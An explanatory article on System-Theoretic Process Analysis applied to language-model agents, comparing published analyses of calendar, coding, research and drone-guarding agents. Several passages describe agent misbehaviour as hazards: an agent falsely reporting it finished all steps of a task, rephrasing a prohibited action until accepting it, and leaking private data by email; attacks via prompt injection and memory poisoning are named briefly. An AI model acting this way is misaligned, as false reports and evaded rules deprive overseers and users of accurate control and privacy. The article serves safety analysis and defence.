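# STPA control structures for language-model agents: controller, advisor or governed process

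## What is an STPA control structure, and what is a language-model agent?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm before it does. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers (people, teams or programs) that send commands to the things they control and get information back. They then look for circumstances in which each command would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method with colleagues, and engineers have used it mostly on aircraft, spacecraft, vehicles and industrial plants. Since 2023 analysts have also applied it to language-model agents, programs in which an AI text model plans a task, operates software tools and answers to people.

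STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older techniques look for component failures. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories devised in 1961 for a missile programme, starts from an unwanted event and traces it down to the component failures that could combine to cause it. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) defines a failure as an event in which a component does not operate according to its specification. Software rarely fails in this sense because it does not wear out. When a program does something dangerous, it is usually executing its instructions correctly, but the instructions are wrong.

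The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is the standard example of an accident in which no part broke. When it unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement made sensors in the footpads send a brief, false touchdown signal. The onboard computer was programmed to shut down the engines on touchdown, and it did so about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that the legs, the sensors and the software all performed as designed. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore the false signal. In STAMP, this accident is a failure of control, because the system did not keep the engines running while the craft was in the air.

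The standard manual, *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), claims that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes they found and many more. Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and the handbook omits the references needed to check this claim. The narrower point that accidents can happen when every part is working does not depend on it.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

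An analysis has four steps. In the first, stakeholders name the losses, which are outcomes they will not accept, such as injury, death, a leak of private data, a damaged reputation or a failed mission. The analysts then derive hazards from the losses. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment.

Take a metro train whose doors a small computer opens and closes at the driver's request. The loss is death or injury. Three hazards could lead to it:

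- H-1: The train moves with a doorway open.
- H-2: A closing doorway traps a person.
- H-3: Passengers cannot leave the train in an emergency.

A passenger sprinting for the train does not belong on this list of hazards, because the designers cannot control how people run. "The train is in motion" does not belong either. People can get hurt on a moving train, but a hazard has to be a state the system never needs to be in, and a train needs to move. "The door sensor breaks" is a possible cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave causes out at this stage because naming them early narrows the search.

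The analyst then turns each hazard into a safety constraint, mostly by negating it. For example, the train must not move with a doorway open. A second kind of constraint applies when the first is violated. If the train does move with a doorway open, something must detect it and keep passengers from harm, though the constraint does not specify how.

In STPA, the analyst defines losses and hazards before drawing any diagram. This order is essential for comparing two diagrams of the same system. If both diagrams start from the same losses and hazards, any difference in the results has to come from the diagrams or the people who drew them. If an analyst draws the diagram first and then writes hazards to suit it, nobody can separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of the hazards. The list can still change later, since Leveson and Thomas say that the hazards "need not be set in stone".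 When the analyst later finds a dangerous command that fits no hazard on the list, they add one. In a fair comparison, they have to add it to the analysis of every diagram.

### The control structure

The second step produces a diagram of the control structure. Controllers are drawn above the things they control. Arrows pointing down are control actions (commands), arrows pointing up are feedback, and sideways arrows are other information. For the metro train, the driver is at the top and sends the door computer requests to open or close the doors. The door computer sends open and close commands to the door motors. Door position and lock status go back up to the computer, and a light in the cab shows the driver when all doors are shut. Another system on board sends the train's speed to the door computer, which is drawn as a sideways arrow.

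The driver controls the door computer, which controls the motors, so the computer is both a controller and a controlled process. This is normal in STPA. The driver also has both roles once the diagram includes the operating company, which sets timetables and procedures.

A controller contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model represents the state of whatever is being controlled. In a human this is a mental model, and in the door computer it is a few stored values: train stopped or moving, doorway clear or blocked, emergency or none. The control algorithm is how the controller uses the process model to choose a command, for instance "open if the driver asks and the train has stopped". Feedback keeps the process model up to date. A process model that no longer matches the facts is one of the most common reasons a sound control algorithm produces a dangerous command.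 Thomas gives four conditions for control, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to find out what state the system is in, and have a model of it.

"Control" has a much broader meaning in STPA than in everyday speech. Leveson and Thomas count almost anything that constrains behaviour, including interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance, law, workplace culture and a person's self-interest. A line in a company's usage policy can therefore be a control action, like a command to a motor. An arrow in the diagram, such as the one from the driver to the door computer, means only that a way to send the request exists, not that the request will be carried out.

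For Leveson and Thomas, a controller makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually with some authority over the thing below it and some supervision of it. Influence alone is not enough. A temperature reading may cause a program to start a fan, but the sensor does not control the program. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to respond, but the declaration does not give the pilot authority over air traffic control. The distinction is harder to apply to software that gives people advice, because a person may follow the advice almost every time.

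### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts take every command in the diagram and ask how it could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. There are four types of UCA, and Leveson and Thomas say this list is provably complete.

| Type | Example from the train door | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
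| Not given | The door computer does not give the open command when the train has stopped and there is smoke on board | H-3 |
| Given | The door computer gives the open command while the train is moving | H-1 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The door computer gives the close command before the last passenger has stepped through | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The door computer stops giving the close command before the doors have locked, and the train leaves | H-1 |

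The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. If "close" were a single pulse, the last row would not exist, and the same danger would appear under another command.

Every entry needs a context. "The door computer gives the open command" is neither safe nor unsafe until the analyst adds "while the train is moving". The context must be the actual state of the system, not the controller's model of it. "Opens the doors because it registers the train as stationary" is therefore a badly written UCA, because it includes a cause, and causes belong to the next step. Safeguards are also left out at this stage. Even if a separate lock would hold the doors shut at speed, the open command goes into the table, because the lock might not work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), one of the analyses of AI companies' systems, also leaves causes and mitigations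 out of this stage.

Each UCA then gives a constraint on one controller. The door computer must not give the open command while the train is moving.

### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or why a safe command would fail to have its effect. The handbook works back from each UCA to find them. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) offers a stricter procedure with four classes of scenario, one for each region of the loop between a controller and its process. All four can start from the same line of the table, where the door computer gives the open command while the train is moving.

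Class 1 concerns the controller's own behaviour. The speed signal correctly showed that the train was moving, but the computer gave the open command anyway. Its rule may put the driver's request above the speed signal, or it may have been in a maintenance mode that ignores speed. Thomas has the analyst examine in turn the controller's responsibilities, algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal modes and any other inputs.

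In class 2 the feedback is at fault because the signal did not show that the train was moving. A broken sensor would explain this, but Thomas also asks for explanations in which nothing has failed. For example, if the wheels lock under braking and slide along a wet rail, a wheel-rotation sensor correctly reports zero.

Class 3 covers the path a command takes. The computer gives no open command, but the door motor receives one anyway, perhaps from a maintenance panel wired to the same motor. In class 4, the controlled process departs from its commands. The motor receives no command, but the doors open because a passenger has pulled the emergency handle or a lock has worn out. The computer gives no unsafe command in this case, so an analysis that ended at the third step would miss the hazard.

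When the hazard comes from a missing command, classes 3 and 4 are reversed. In class 3, the computer sends the open command but it never arrives. In class 4, the command arrives but the doors stay shut. If the analysis covers security, the handbook adds a check at every point in the loop for whether an adversary could inject, alter, block or read the signal.

Thomas says that the four classes have revealed overlooked scenarios in every project that used them, over eight years and in fields from spacecraft to software at Google. He also says they make results depend less on who does the analysis. Both claims are based on his observations of projects in his own circle, without measurements, and he concedes that the classes take longer to teach and learn. They still give analysts a common vocabulary for where in a loop a problem starts.

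### The agent and its principals

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, a surrounding program runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model instructions, a task and a description of the tools it may use, such as a file editor, a search service or a payment system. The model writes a plan, or the next step of one, followed by a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and its settings. The program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives in the next round. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer, the agent reaches a limit on time or cost, or somebody stops it.

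Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent looks up an order, reads the record, checks it against the shop's rules, and instructs the payment system to return the money. In STPA terms, the refund instruction is a control action and the order record is feedback. Much of the agent's process model is in the text accumulated so far.

An agent also has principals, the people and organisations whose instructions it is meant to follow. There are usually three: the developer, which trains the model and sets its general limits; the deploying organisation, here the shop, which writes the standing instructions and decides which tools to connect; and the user, who gives the agent a particular task. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, an AI company whose engineers use its own model to write code is both developer and deploying organisation. The author of a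 web page or email that the agent reads is not a principal, even if the text contains instructions.

### Three roles for the model

A language model can take three roles in a control structure. It is a tool controller if its commands change the state of tools or data. It is an advisor if it only informs a person, who issues the command. It is a governed process if people or software instruct, restrict, monitor or stop it.

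The refund agent is a tool controller when it returns the money itself and an advisor when it drafts a recommendation and a clerk issues the refund. In both cases it is also a governed process, because a manager sets its spending limit and can switch it off. Published analyses emphasize different roles. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, lists a language model among its controllers, while *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI company's internal use of its models as the controlled process.

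Sources differ on how much the choice of role matters. Leveson and Thomas write in the handbook that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. For example, an analyst who draws a command as feedback by mistake will miss it in the third step, which examines only commands, but will find the same danger in the fourth step when asking what happens if that feedback is missing or late. This reasoning is sound for one misplaced arrow, provided that the analyst carries out the fourth step in full, but it applies less clearly to two diagrams that differ in their whole layout. Carlucci and colleagues expect more variation. They write that drawing the boundary, naming the losses and deciding what counts as a controller are all matters of judgement, and that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive at different control structures and different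 hazards.

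## Which published analyses are there, and what role does each give the model?

Few published analyses apply STPA to a system built around a language model. An analysis counts here if it appeared in 2023 or later and applies STPA, or a declared adaptation of it, to a system that contains a language model. This excludes a fast-growing literature in which a language model carries out STPA on some other system. For example, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) used ChatGPT, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o.

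Some papers come close but don't qualify. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, give STPA as a keyword and match twelve classic causes of human error, such as fatigue and distraction, to weaknesses in agents, but they draw no control structure and list no unsafe control actions. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an undated and self-published paper, discusses systems that contain a language model, but its worked example is a household smoke alarm that doesn't contain one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* does qualify, though it is unusual because language models carry out the STPA on a tool that itself contains a language model.

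### From proposals to agents

Proposals to use STPA in AI safety came before the published analyses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* credits Dobbe (2022) and Koessler and Schuett (2023) with making the case for it. Khlaaf (2023) proposed it for studying behaviour that emerges when the parts of a complex system interact. Carlucci and colleagues later cited Koessler and Schuett when they set aside fault trees and similar techniques. Those techniques assume a clear triggering event, but people can lose control of an AI system gradually, without one.

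*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted the STPA steps to AI systems in general. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the case studies that Rismani and co-workers published the same year covered narrow systems.

Analyses of agents date from 2025. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analyzed a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails and fetches its information from an outside service. In June 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined how a research agent inside an AI company could leak the company's code. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, imagined an intelligence agency that uses an agent to search chat messages for bomb threats.

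At least four more analyses appeared in the first seven months of 2026. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, analysed an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines a tool for drafting hazard analyses. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in a set of slides titled *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, analysed an agent that directs a swarm of drones guarding a military base. Their diagram labels the box only "Agent", but they list "LLM memory-poisoning" among the attacks, so the agent includes a language model. Other analyses may also be in formats that are easy to miss, so the count of seven in a year and a half is a minimum.

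The drone exercise also gives some evidence on how much results depend on the analysts. Walsh and colleagues used STPA-Sec, a version of the method that looks for attacks as well as accidents. A defending team worked from the real design. An attacking team did not know the design, so it inferred what any such system would have to do and looked for ways to make it go wrong. Both teams listed the same four losses, although the defenders ranked loss of life first and the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards nearly matched too, except that the defenders missed the case of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

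The teams differed much more over how the hazards could come about. The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which the defenders had anticipated 10. Some of that gap is expected, since attackers look for what defenders overlook. The pattern still makes sense, because two teams can agree on losses and hazards, which describe what must not happen, without sharing a diagram, while scenarios depend on the details of a particular control loop.

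### Finding the model's role in a diagram

The arrows show which of the three roles a model has. If an arrow runs from the model to something it changes, such as a file or a drone's route, the model is a tool controller. An advisor's output goes to a person instead. In a governed process, commands enter the model.

Carlucci and colleagues give the coding agent more than one role in a single diagram. They draw it below a software engineer and a safety and security team, which give it commands, and above the company's codebase, to which it gives commands.

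Almost every agent is a governed process in this sense, because somebody writes its instructions. The label means little unless the analysts also took those commands through the third step of STPA and asked how each could be unsafe. The trail assistant is an advisor to the hiker, since it suggests a route and the hiker decides where to walk. But Hong and colleagues analysed the command from the data scientists who change the model's version or rewrite its prompt, not the advice to the hiker. Their unsafe control actions therefore concern a governed process.

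Requests for information are a borderline case. The trail assistant sends a query to an outside service, so the control structure has an arrow leaving the model, but the query changes nothing in that service. Likewise, one of the calendar agent's three tools only lists events. The agent is a tool controller because its other two tools edit events and send emails.

In an example from Doshi and colleagues, the agent asks the user whether to move a meeting, and the user says yes. That approval is a command to the model. The agent is still a tool controller, because it edits the calendar and writes to the other attendees itself.

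The analyses also differ in what the box around the model includes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* draws separate boxes for the model and its "scaffold layer", the program that surrounds it. The scaffold counts as a controller, so resetting the model's memory is a command that it could give too late or without effect. The drone diagram has a single agent box. Any memory reset would happen inside that box, and an analyst working from the diagram would have no reason to examine it.

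### The archetypes of Barrett and colleagues

Barrett and colleagues classify whole control systems rather than the model's place in them. Their list, which they call "likely non-exhaustive", includes four basic layouts, which the shop's refund agent can illustrate:

- People control an AI directly, as when the shop's staff rewrite the agent's instructions.
- People control a larger system that includes an AI, as when a manager runs a refund department in which the agent works beside clerks.
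- People use an automated controller, which may or may not contain an AI, to control something else. The agent issues refunds on the shop's behalf.
- A person is the controller and uses an AI as an aid. A clerk reads the agent's recommendation and decides.

The first two correspond to the governed process, the third to the tool controller and the fourth to the advisor. The third match is loose, because a simple program with fixed rules also fits that layout. Barrett and colleagues also describe control systems that are stacked in layers (with regulators above company managers, for instance), that affect neighbouring systems, that differ for each stage of an AI's life cycle, or that someone is trying to subvert.

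The paper analyses one layout in detail, in which a human controller oversees a process that contains an AI during normal operation. It leaves automated AI controllers, AI-aided humans, higher layers of management and interactions between several agents for future work. It recognises that an AI "may have a dual-role" as controller and controlled process, since people train and monitor it but it also makes its own decisions from what it observes.

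Treating the agent as the controlled process affects what the analysis can find. The commands Barrett and colleagues suggest for the operating phase all come from the human side. They are updating the agent's instructions, putting another AI in charge of it, adding safeguards to its interface and shutting it down. If the agent deleted a customer database, the deletion would not be an unsafe control action, because the agent's own commands stay inside the controlled process. It could still appear in the fourth step, as a process departing from the commands it receives.

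### The analyses compared

In the table, the role is the one that the analysts examined, which is sometimes different from the role the model has in use.

| Study | System | Role examined | What the model commands | Who commands the model | What the study prints | Help from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, February 2025 | Assistant that recommends hiking trails | Governed process | Look-ups of trail information | Data scientists, who change the model or its prompt | Diagram; sample UCAs and loss scenarios | GPT-4o suggested items at every step |
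| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, June 2025 | Research agent inside an AI company | Governed process and tool controller | Code files and a web browser | User, safety team and scaffold program | Two diagrams; UCA table for four commands; loss scenarios for four UCAs | Proposed as a way to do more analysis |
| Barrett and colleagues, December 2025 | Agent that flags bomb threats in chats | Governed process | Nothing outside its own box | Human controller | General diagram; UCAs and loss scenarios for the example in an appendix | None credited |
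| Doshi and colleagues, January 2026 | Calendar agent | Tool controller | Calendar changes and emails | User | No diagram, UCA table or loss scenarios | None reported |
| Walsh and colleagues, March 2026 | Agent that directs guard drones | Tool controller | Drone missions, through a tool server | Human operator | Diagram; one UCA with three attack scenarios | None reported |
| Carlucci and colleagues, June 2026 | Coding agent inside an AI company | Governed process and tool controller | Changes to the codebase | Software engineer, safety and security team | Diagram; one UCA and two loss scenarios, with full lists in an appendix | Models drafted and grouped the loss scenarios |
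| *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, July 2026 | Tool that drafts hazard analyses | Advisor | Text of a draft analysis | Engineer who runs the tool | Controllers, commands and hazards in prose; the tool's output omits loss scenarios | Models ran the analysis |

The advisor role has the least evidence. Three of the seven systems mostly inform people (the trail assistant, the chat monitor and the drafting tool), but only for the drafting tool did the analysts treat the model's output as a command that could be unsafe. Its classification is debatable. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists the model as a controller, but it counts as an advisor here because an engineer reads the draft and decides what to do with it. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) may be a second case. It applied STPA-Sec to a decision-support system with generative and predictive components, and one of its unsafe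 control actions was an AI output that bypasses validation. However, the generative components may not be language models.

The table includes the calendar study because Doshi and colleagues say they adapted STPA. They start with what each stakeholder values, turn those values into losses, look for behaviour that could cause the losses, and write requirements to prevent it. They skip the control structure, so their study can show what a tool-using agent might do wrong but not what drawing the agent as a controller adds.

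Some of the seven studies also share authors, so they are not fully independent. Yining Hong and Christian Kästner worked on both the trail assistant and the calendar agent, and Sean Fillingham co-wrote both Barrett and colleagues' paper and Carlucci and colleagues'. The two studies of agents inside AI companies examine the most similar systems, but the losses they consider differ. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* covers the theft of intellectual property, and Carlucci and colleagues add the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure.

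None of the seven analyses comes from a company that develops language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that the safety frameworks these companies publish mention workshops and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards. Outside analysts therefore have to invent a system or piece one together from public documents. Carlucci and colleagues pieced theirs together, and they say that without operational data they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. Of the seven, only *Who Analyses the Analyser?* analyses a program that its own authors built and ran.

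Counting hazards across the rows would be misleading because the studies use the word differently. *From Silos to Systems* defines a hazard as a condition that "could be a potential source of harm", which is looser than the handbook's rule that a hazard must lead to a loss in the worst case. Hong and colleagues go further and list the lack of a central monitoring dashboard as a hazard. Under the handbook's rule, that is a missing safeguard and belongs in the fourth step as a cause.

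In three of the seven studies, language models suggested or wrote some of the results, which also makes the studies harder to compare. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios the analysts consider. If two of these studies list similar causes, it may be because similar models proposed them.

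## What hazards appear when the model commands the tools?

A model that controls tools can cause harm even when every tool carries out its commands correctly. Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent is a small example. It resolves clashes after each edit to a user's calendar. Often either event could move, and the other people involved need to know, so an agent that can negotiate by email is more useful than fixed rules. The agent has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes the details of one event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

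In the example, a user adds an "STD treatment appointment" (for a sexually transmitted disease) from noon to one o'clock the next day. It overlaps with an hour-long work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues of the change in an email that discloses the appointment.

The agent leaked the information while telling people about a change, without being attacked. An attacker could cause a similar leak by hiding instructions in a calendar entry (prompt injection). The user approved the move, but the approval question covered only the meeting's time, not the contents of an email. The agent's process model was accurate about the calendar but did not include who was allowed to know about each event.

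Doshi and colleagues object to relying on a second language model to read each outgoing email and stop the sensitive ones. A developer would first have to foresee this kind of leak, they argue, and the checker could still fail to recognise a title as sensitive or could block harmless messages. They want a guarantee and would give the agent less freedom to get one. They also limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might be asked to do anything.

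### From stakeholders to specifications

The calendar example shows how Doshi and colleagues get from values to requirements. The user, a direct stakeholder, values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees, who are indirect stakeholders, value timely communication, so another loss is late news of a change. After deciding which losses matter enough to address, Doshi and colleagues write two requirements:

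- REQ1: Notification emails include only essential event details (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- REQ2: Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A language model can interpret words such as "essential" and "promptly", but a program cannot check them. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate each requirement into a specification that refers only to data and tool calls:

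- SPEC1: All details of an event are private to people who do not attend it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Users may confirm privacy labels. Every `send_email` call must leave out data that is private to the recipient.
- SPEC2: Each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one `send_email` to every attendee.

SPEC1 constrains information flow, or where data may go, and SPEC2 constrains the order of calls. Translating REQ1 into SPEC1 makes the privacy rule much easier to apply, because REQ1 requires a judgment about whether a medical appointment is private, while SPEC1 requires only knowing that Bob does not attend it.

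The word "derived" can make the two specifications conflict. The agent moved the meeting because of the appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is derived from private information and must not be shared with Bob. SPEC2 would then require an email that SPEC1 forbids. Doshi and colleagues recognise the general problem that a tool's output becomes part of the text the model uses for all its later reasoning. They cite research on tracking influence more narrowly, and their design lets the user release information by confirming it. But the two specifications don't define which influences count, so a developer still has to decide.

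### Four tiers of enforcement

The specifications would be enforced by a separate program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, so that the agent cannot get around them. The program sorts what the agent does into four tiers:

- **Blocklist:** The program always refuses these flows. Private data may not enter `send_email`.
- **Mustlist:** The program requires these flows. After each `update_event`, the agent must email each attendee once.
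- **Allowlist:** These flows go ahead without asking the user. The first email to each attendee after an update needs no approval.
- **Confirmation:** The user decides. If an email would include private information, the user has to agree to it.

Developers can set the tiers more or less strictly. The most conservative policy that Doshi and colleagues describe blocks every email after a `list_events` call. A looser one hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could allow emails that follow an approved template, or ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. Asking less often also makes each confirmation more useful, because people who see constant prompts stop reading them.

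The most conservative policy may prevent the agent from doing its job. If the agent has to list events to find a clash, the policy blocks the email that SPEC2 requires after an update. The developer has to weigh one stakeholder's privacy against the other's need for timely notice, and the tiers only make that choice explicit.

The intercepting program also needs facts about the tools and the data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, provides only optional hints and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would make three labels compulsory:

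- capabilities, such as read-only, read-write or execute
- confidentiality, meaning whether the data is sensitive
- trust level, meaning whether the tool's outputs are verified

With these labels, the program can refuse to pass private data to any tool that writes to the outside world. If a label marks it as unclear whether a field contains personal information, the program can ask the user.

In STPA terms, the labels are the intercepting program's process model, and the program is only as reliable as those labels. Doshi and colleagues say developers can probably trust the labels on a company's own tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest using trusted vendors or requiring certification.

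### What the model check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea of the intercepting program on a formal model written in Alloy, a logic-based language for describing objects and the relations between them. They had not built the program when they published. Their model contains execution steps, tool functions and messages, and each message has labels for confidentiality and integrity. The model defines each danger with a predicate, a condition that is either true or false in a given state. For example, `private_leak` is true when private data reaches an unauthorised tool.

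The Alloy Analyzer then searches for a sequence of steps that makes a dangerous predicate true. Without the policies, it quickly found violations, including private data in an external email. With the policies and the required steps in place, such as user confirmation before data goes to an untrusted destination, it found none. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without a leak, so at least in this model the rules do not prevent the agent from working.

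Alloy searches exhaustively only up to a fixed size, which Doshi and colleagues do not report. Any violation it finds is a real flaw in the formal model, but if it finds none, a sequence longer than the bound could still produce one. Their statement that Alloy confirms violations "cannot occur with the given tools" is therefore stronger than the check supports.

Even with a larger bound, the check assumes that the labels are correct and that tools do only what the model specifies. It also looks only for dangers written as predicates, so the Analyzer will not report a meeting moved to the wrong day unless someone has written a predicate for it. The result shows that the rules are consistent with the dangers considered by the people who wrote them, which is useful before building a system, but it is not evidence about a running agent.

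### What a table of unsafe control actions would add

Doshi and colleagues' paper is only five pages long, and two of them had already used a control structure for the trail assistant, so they clearly know the steps they skipped. The omission still matters, as applying the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) to the agent's three tools shows.

Three hazards fit the losses and risks that the paper mentions:

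- H-1: A person has private details of an event they do not attend.
- H-2: An attendee has the wrong time or place for an event.
- H-3: An event starts while the user's calendar contains a clash or an error.

The entries below are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | The agent does not list events when the user has added one that overlaps another (H-3) | The agent lists unrelated private events while it is arranging a meeting with colleagues (H-1) | The agent lists events before the user's latest edit has reached the calendar (H-3) |
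| `update_event` | The agent updates neither event when two that the user must attend overlap (H-3) | The agent moves a meeting that has to take place at its original time (H-3) | The agent moves a meeting when attendees are already on their way (H-2) |
| `send_email` | The agent does not email an attendee after moving a meeting (H-2) | The agent emails a colleague the details of an appointment the colleague does not attend (H-1) | The agent emails a new time before the user has agreed to it (H-2) |

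SPEC1 and SPEC2 address two of these nine entries, both in the email row. SPEC1 would also stop the leak that could follow from listing private events. The middle row is almost unprotected because the specifications require only an email after an update. An agent could move the user's most important meeting to midnight, promptly tell everyone, and satisfy both. Doshi and colleagues do name rescheduled high-priority meetings and overwritten events among the risks, and they present the two requirements as examples rather than a complete set. But a method that starts from values relies on someone thinking of the right value, whereas a table requires the analyst to fill in a cell for each combination or explain why it does not apply.

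Hazards in the "not given" column are the hardest for an intercepting program to prevent, because the program acts only when a call arrives, and an agent that ignores a clash makes no call. The mustlist handles some missing commands by tying them to an earlier one, as SPEC2 does with the email. A rule to catch the ignored clash would have to start from the user's edit, which is not an agent action. A control structure would have included that edit as an input to the agent.

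The fourth step would have added scenarios from Thomas's class 4, in which the controlled process departs from its commands. For example, SPEC2 requires an email after each `update_event` call, whether or not the update succeeded. If the calendar service rejects the change, or an attendee's own software changes the event back a moment later, the agent will have told everyone a time that the calendar does not show. The intercepting program would also have its own box in the diagram, with its own unsafe commands, such as blocking a notice that an attendee urgently needs.

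The table omits the duration type because each tool call is a single event. The type would apply if the analyst treated a whole email negotiation as one command, since the agent could stop before everyone had replied. Analysts disagree on how to use this type. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies the method to a drone controller that learned by trial and error and contains no language model. It lists one UCA of each type for the drone's one command to avoid an obstacle, but the duration entry is about magnitude. At first it covers avoiding the obstacle too weakly, and later also too strongly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* instead gives an incorrectly specified command as an example of the "given" type.

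Nearly all the danger in an email an agent sends comes from its recipients and text, so the single table cell for providing `send_email` has to cover every wrong addressee, false statement and disclosure. An analyst who writes only one entry per cell will record one of these dangers and miss the others.

### Why the model would issue such a command

Bellay and colleagues compare agents with people to explain what causes unsafe commands. Several of the weaknesses they identify in agents affect a controller's process model. The agent's counterpart of fatigue is a task that needs more context than the model can process, which makes it lose earlier instructions, including safety rules. Another weakness is an "opaque API", a tool whose description does not match what it does, such as one labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. An agent that called this tool to deliver a pizza would be choosing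 the right command according to its process model, but the process model would be wrong about what the tool does.

Other weaknesses affect how the agent chooses actions. In a mosaic action, steps that are harmless on their own add up to something forbidden. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an armed vehicle that may not target civilians but does so by issuing "look" and "shoot" as separate commands. They also warn that, because an agent reads its own output in each round of its loop, it may reject a prohibited action, rephrase it several times, and eventually accept a version of it.

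An agent can also send wrong feedback to the people above it. It might do only the first and last steps of a five-step task and report that it had done all five. This report gives the person in charge a false process model, which may make that person's next command unsafe. The report does not add an unsafe command to the agent's own row in the table.

This paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments of its own. Some of its comparisons are loose. In people, a lack of assertiveness means failing to speak up, but Bellay and colleagues match it to output that is irrelevant to the next component, and elsewhere to a model that loses track of its rules. The comparisons show that many agent errors have a familiar form, but not that they are as common as human errors or respond to the same remedies.

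The more useful idea is the distinction, from research on human error, between the person approach and the system approach. The person approach blames an individual and tries to correct them, which for agents means training the model further. The system approach expects errors and designs the surroundings to catch them. Bellay and colleagues favour combining the two, and propose restricted languages for an agent's inputs and outputs that other programs can verify, tools that check whether a request is reasonable, and separate "critic" agents that look for dangerous combinations of steps.

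Like the calendar study, this puts part of the check outside the model that issues the command. Bellay and colleagues also want the agent to work through the possible consequences of its plan before acting, whereas Doshi and colleagues class safeguards that depend on a model's judgement as improvements in reliability, which cannot provide a guarantee. When a language model is the controller, the system approach means assuming that every entry in the table will eventually happen and asking what stops the harm when it does.

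### Drones and code review

The drone exercise of Walsh and colleagues is the other study in which the model mainly controls tools, and the only one of the seven that involves moving machines. A human operator tells the agent what is wanted, and the agent sends mission commands through a tool server to the software that flies the drones. Position and status return by the same route. A separate computer vision model reports what the sensors detect. Because the agent's commands can have physical effects, the defenders' hazards include a drone too close to the ground or to another object in flight. The defenders also listed false detections, missed detections and the release of information to unauthorized people.

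The slides include only one UCA: "Drone does not issue alert when unidentified individual is present". It is numbered UCA-05, so the defenders must have had others. The choice is odd because alerts travel upwards from the agent to the operator in the control diagram, which makes them feedback. Under the handbook's method, a missing alert would normally belong in the fourth step, as a reason for the operator's failure to respond. The mission commands, which make the agent a tool controller, have no published UCA.

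The 20 attacks that Walsh and colleagues name mostly reach the agent through its surroundings. Only two are clearly aimed at a language model, one through text placed in the physical environment and one through its memory. Most of the others act on sensors, communications or the vision model. In one, the attackers create ambiguous signals, and the drone leaves its route to investigate them as its designers instructed, without any part failing or disobeying. The defenders had no protection against this attack, and it counted as a success for the attackers in the exercise.

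These results are judgements about how the attacks would fare, not flight tests, and the attackers were looking for weaknesses in the whole system. A team that only tried to trick the model might have produced a very different list. Still, ten of the 21 attacks were judged at least partly successful, and an analyst who examined only the model would have missed most of those that work through sensors.

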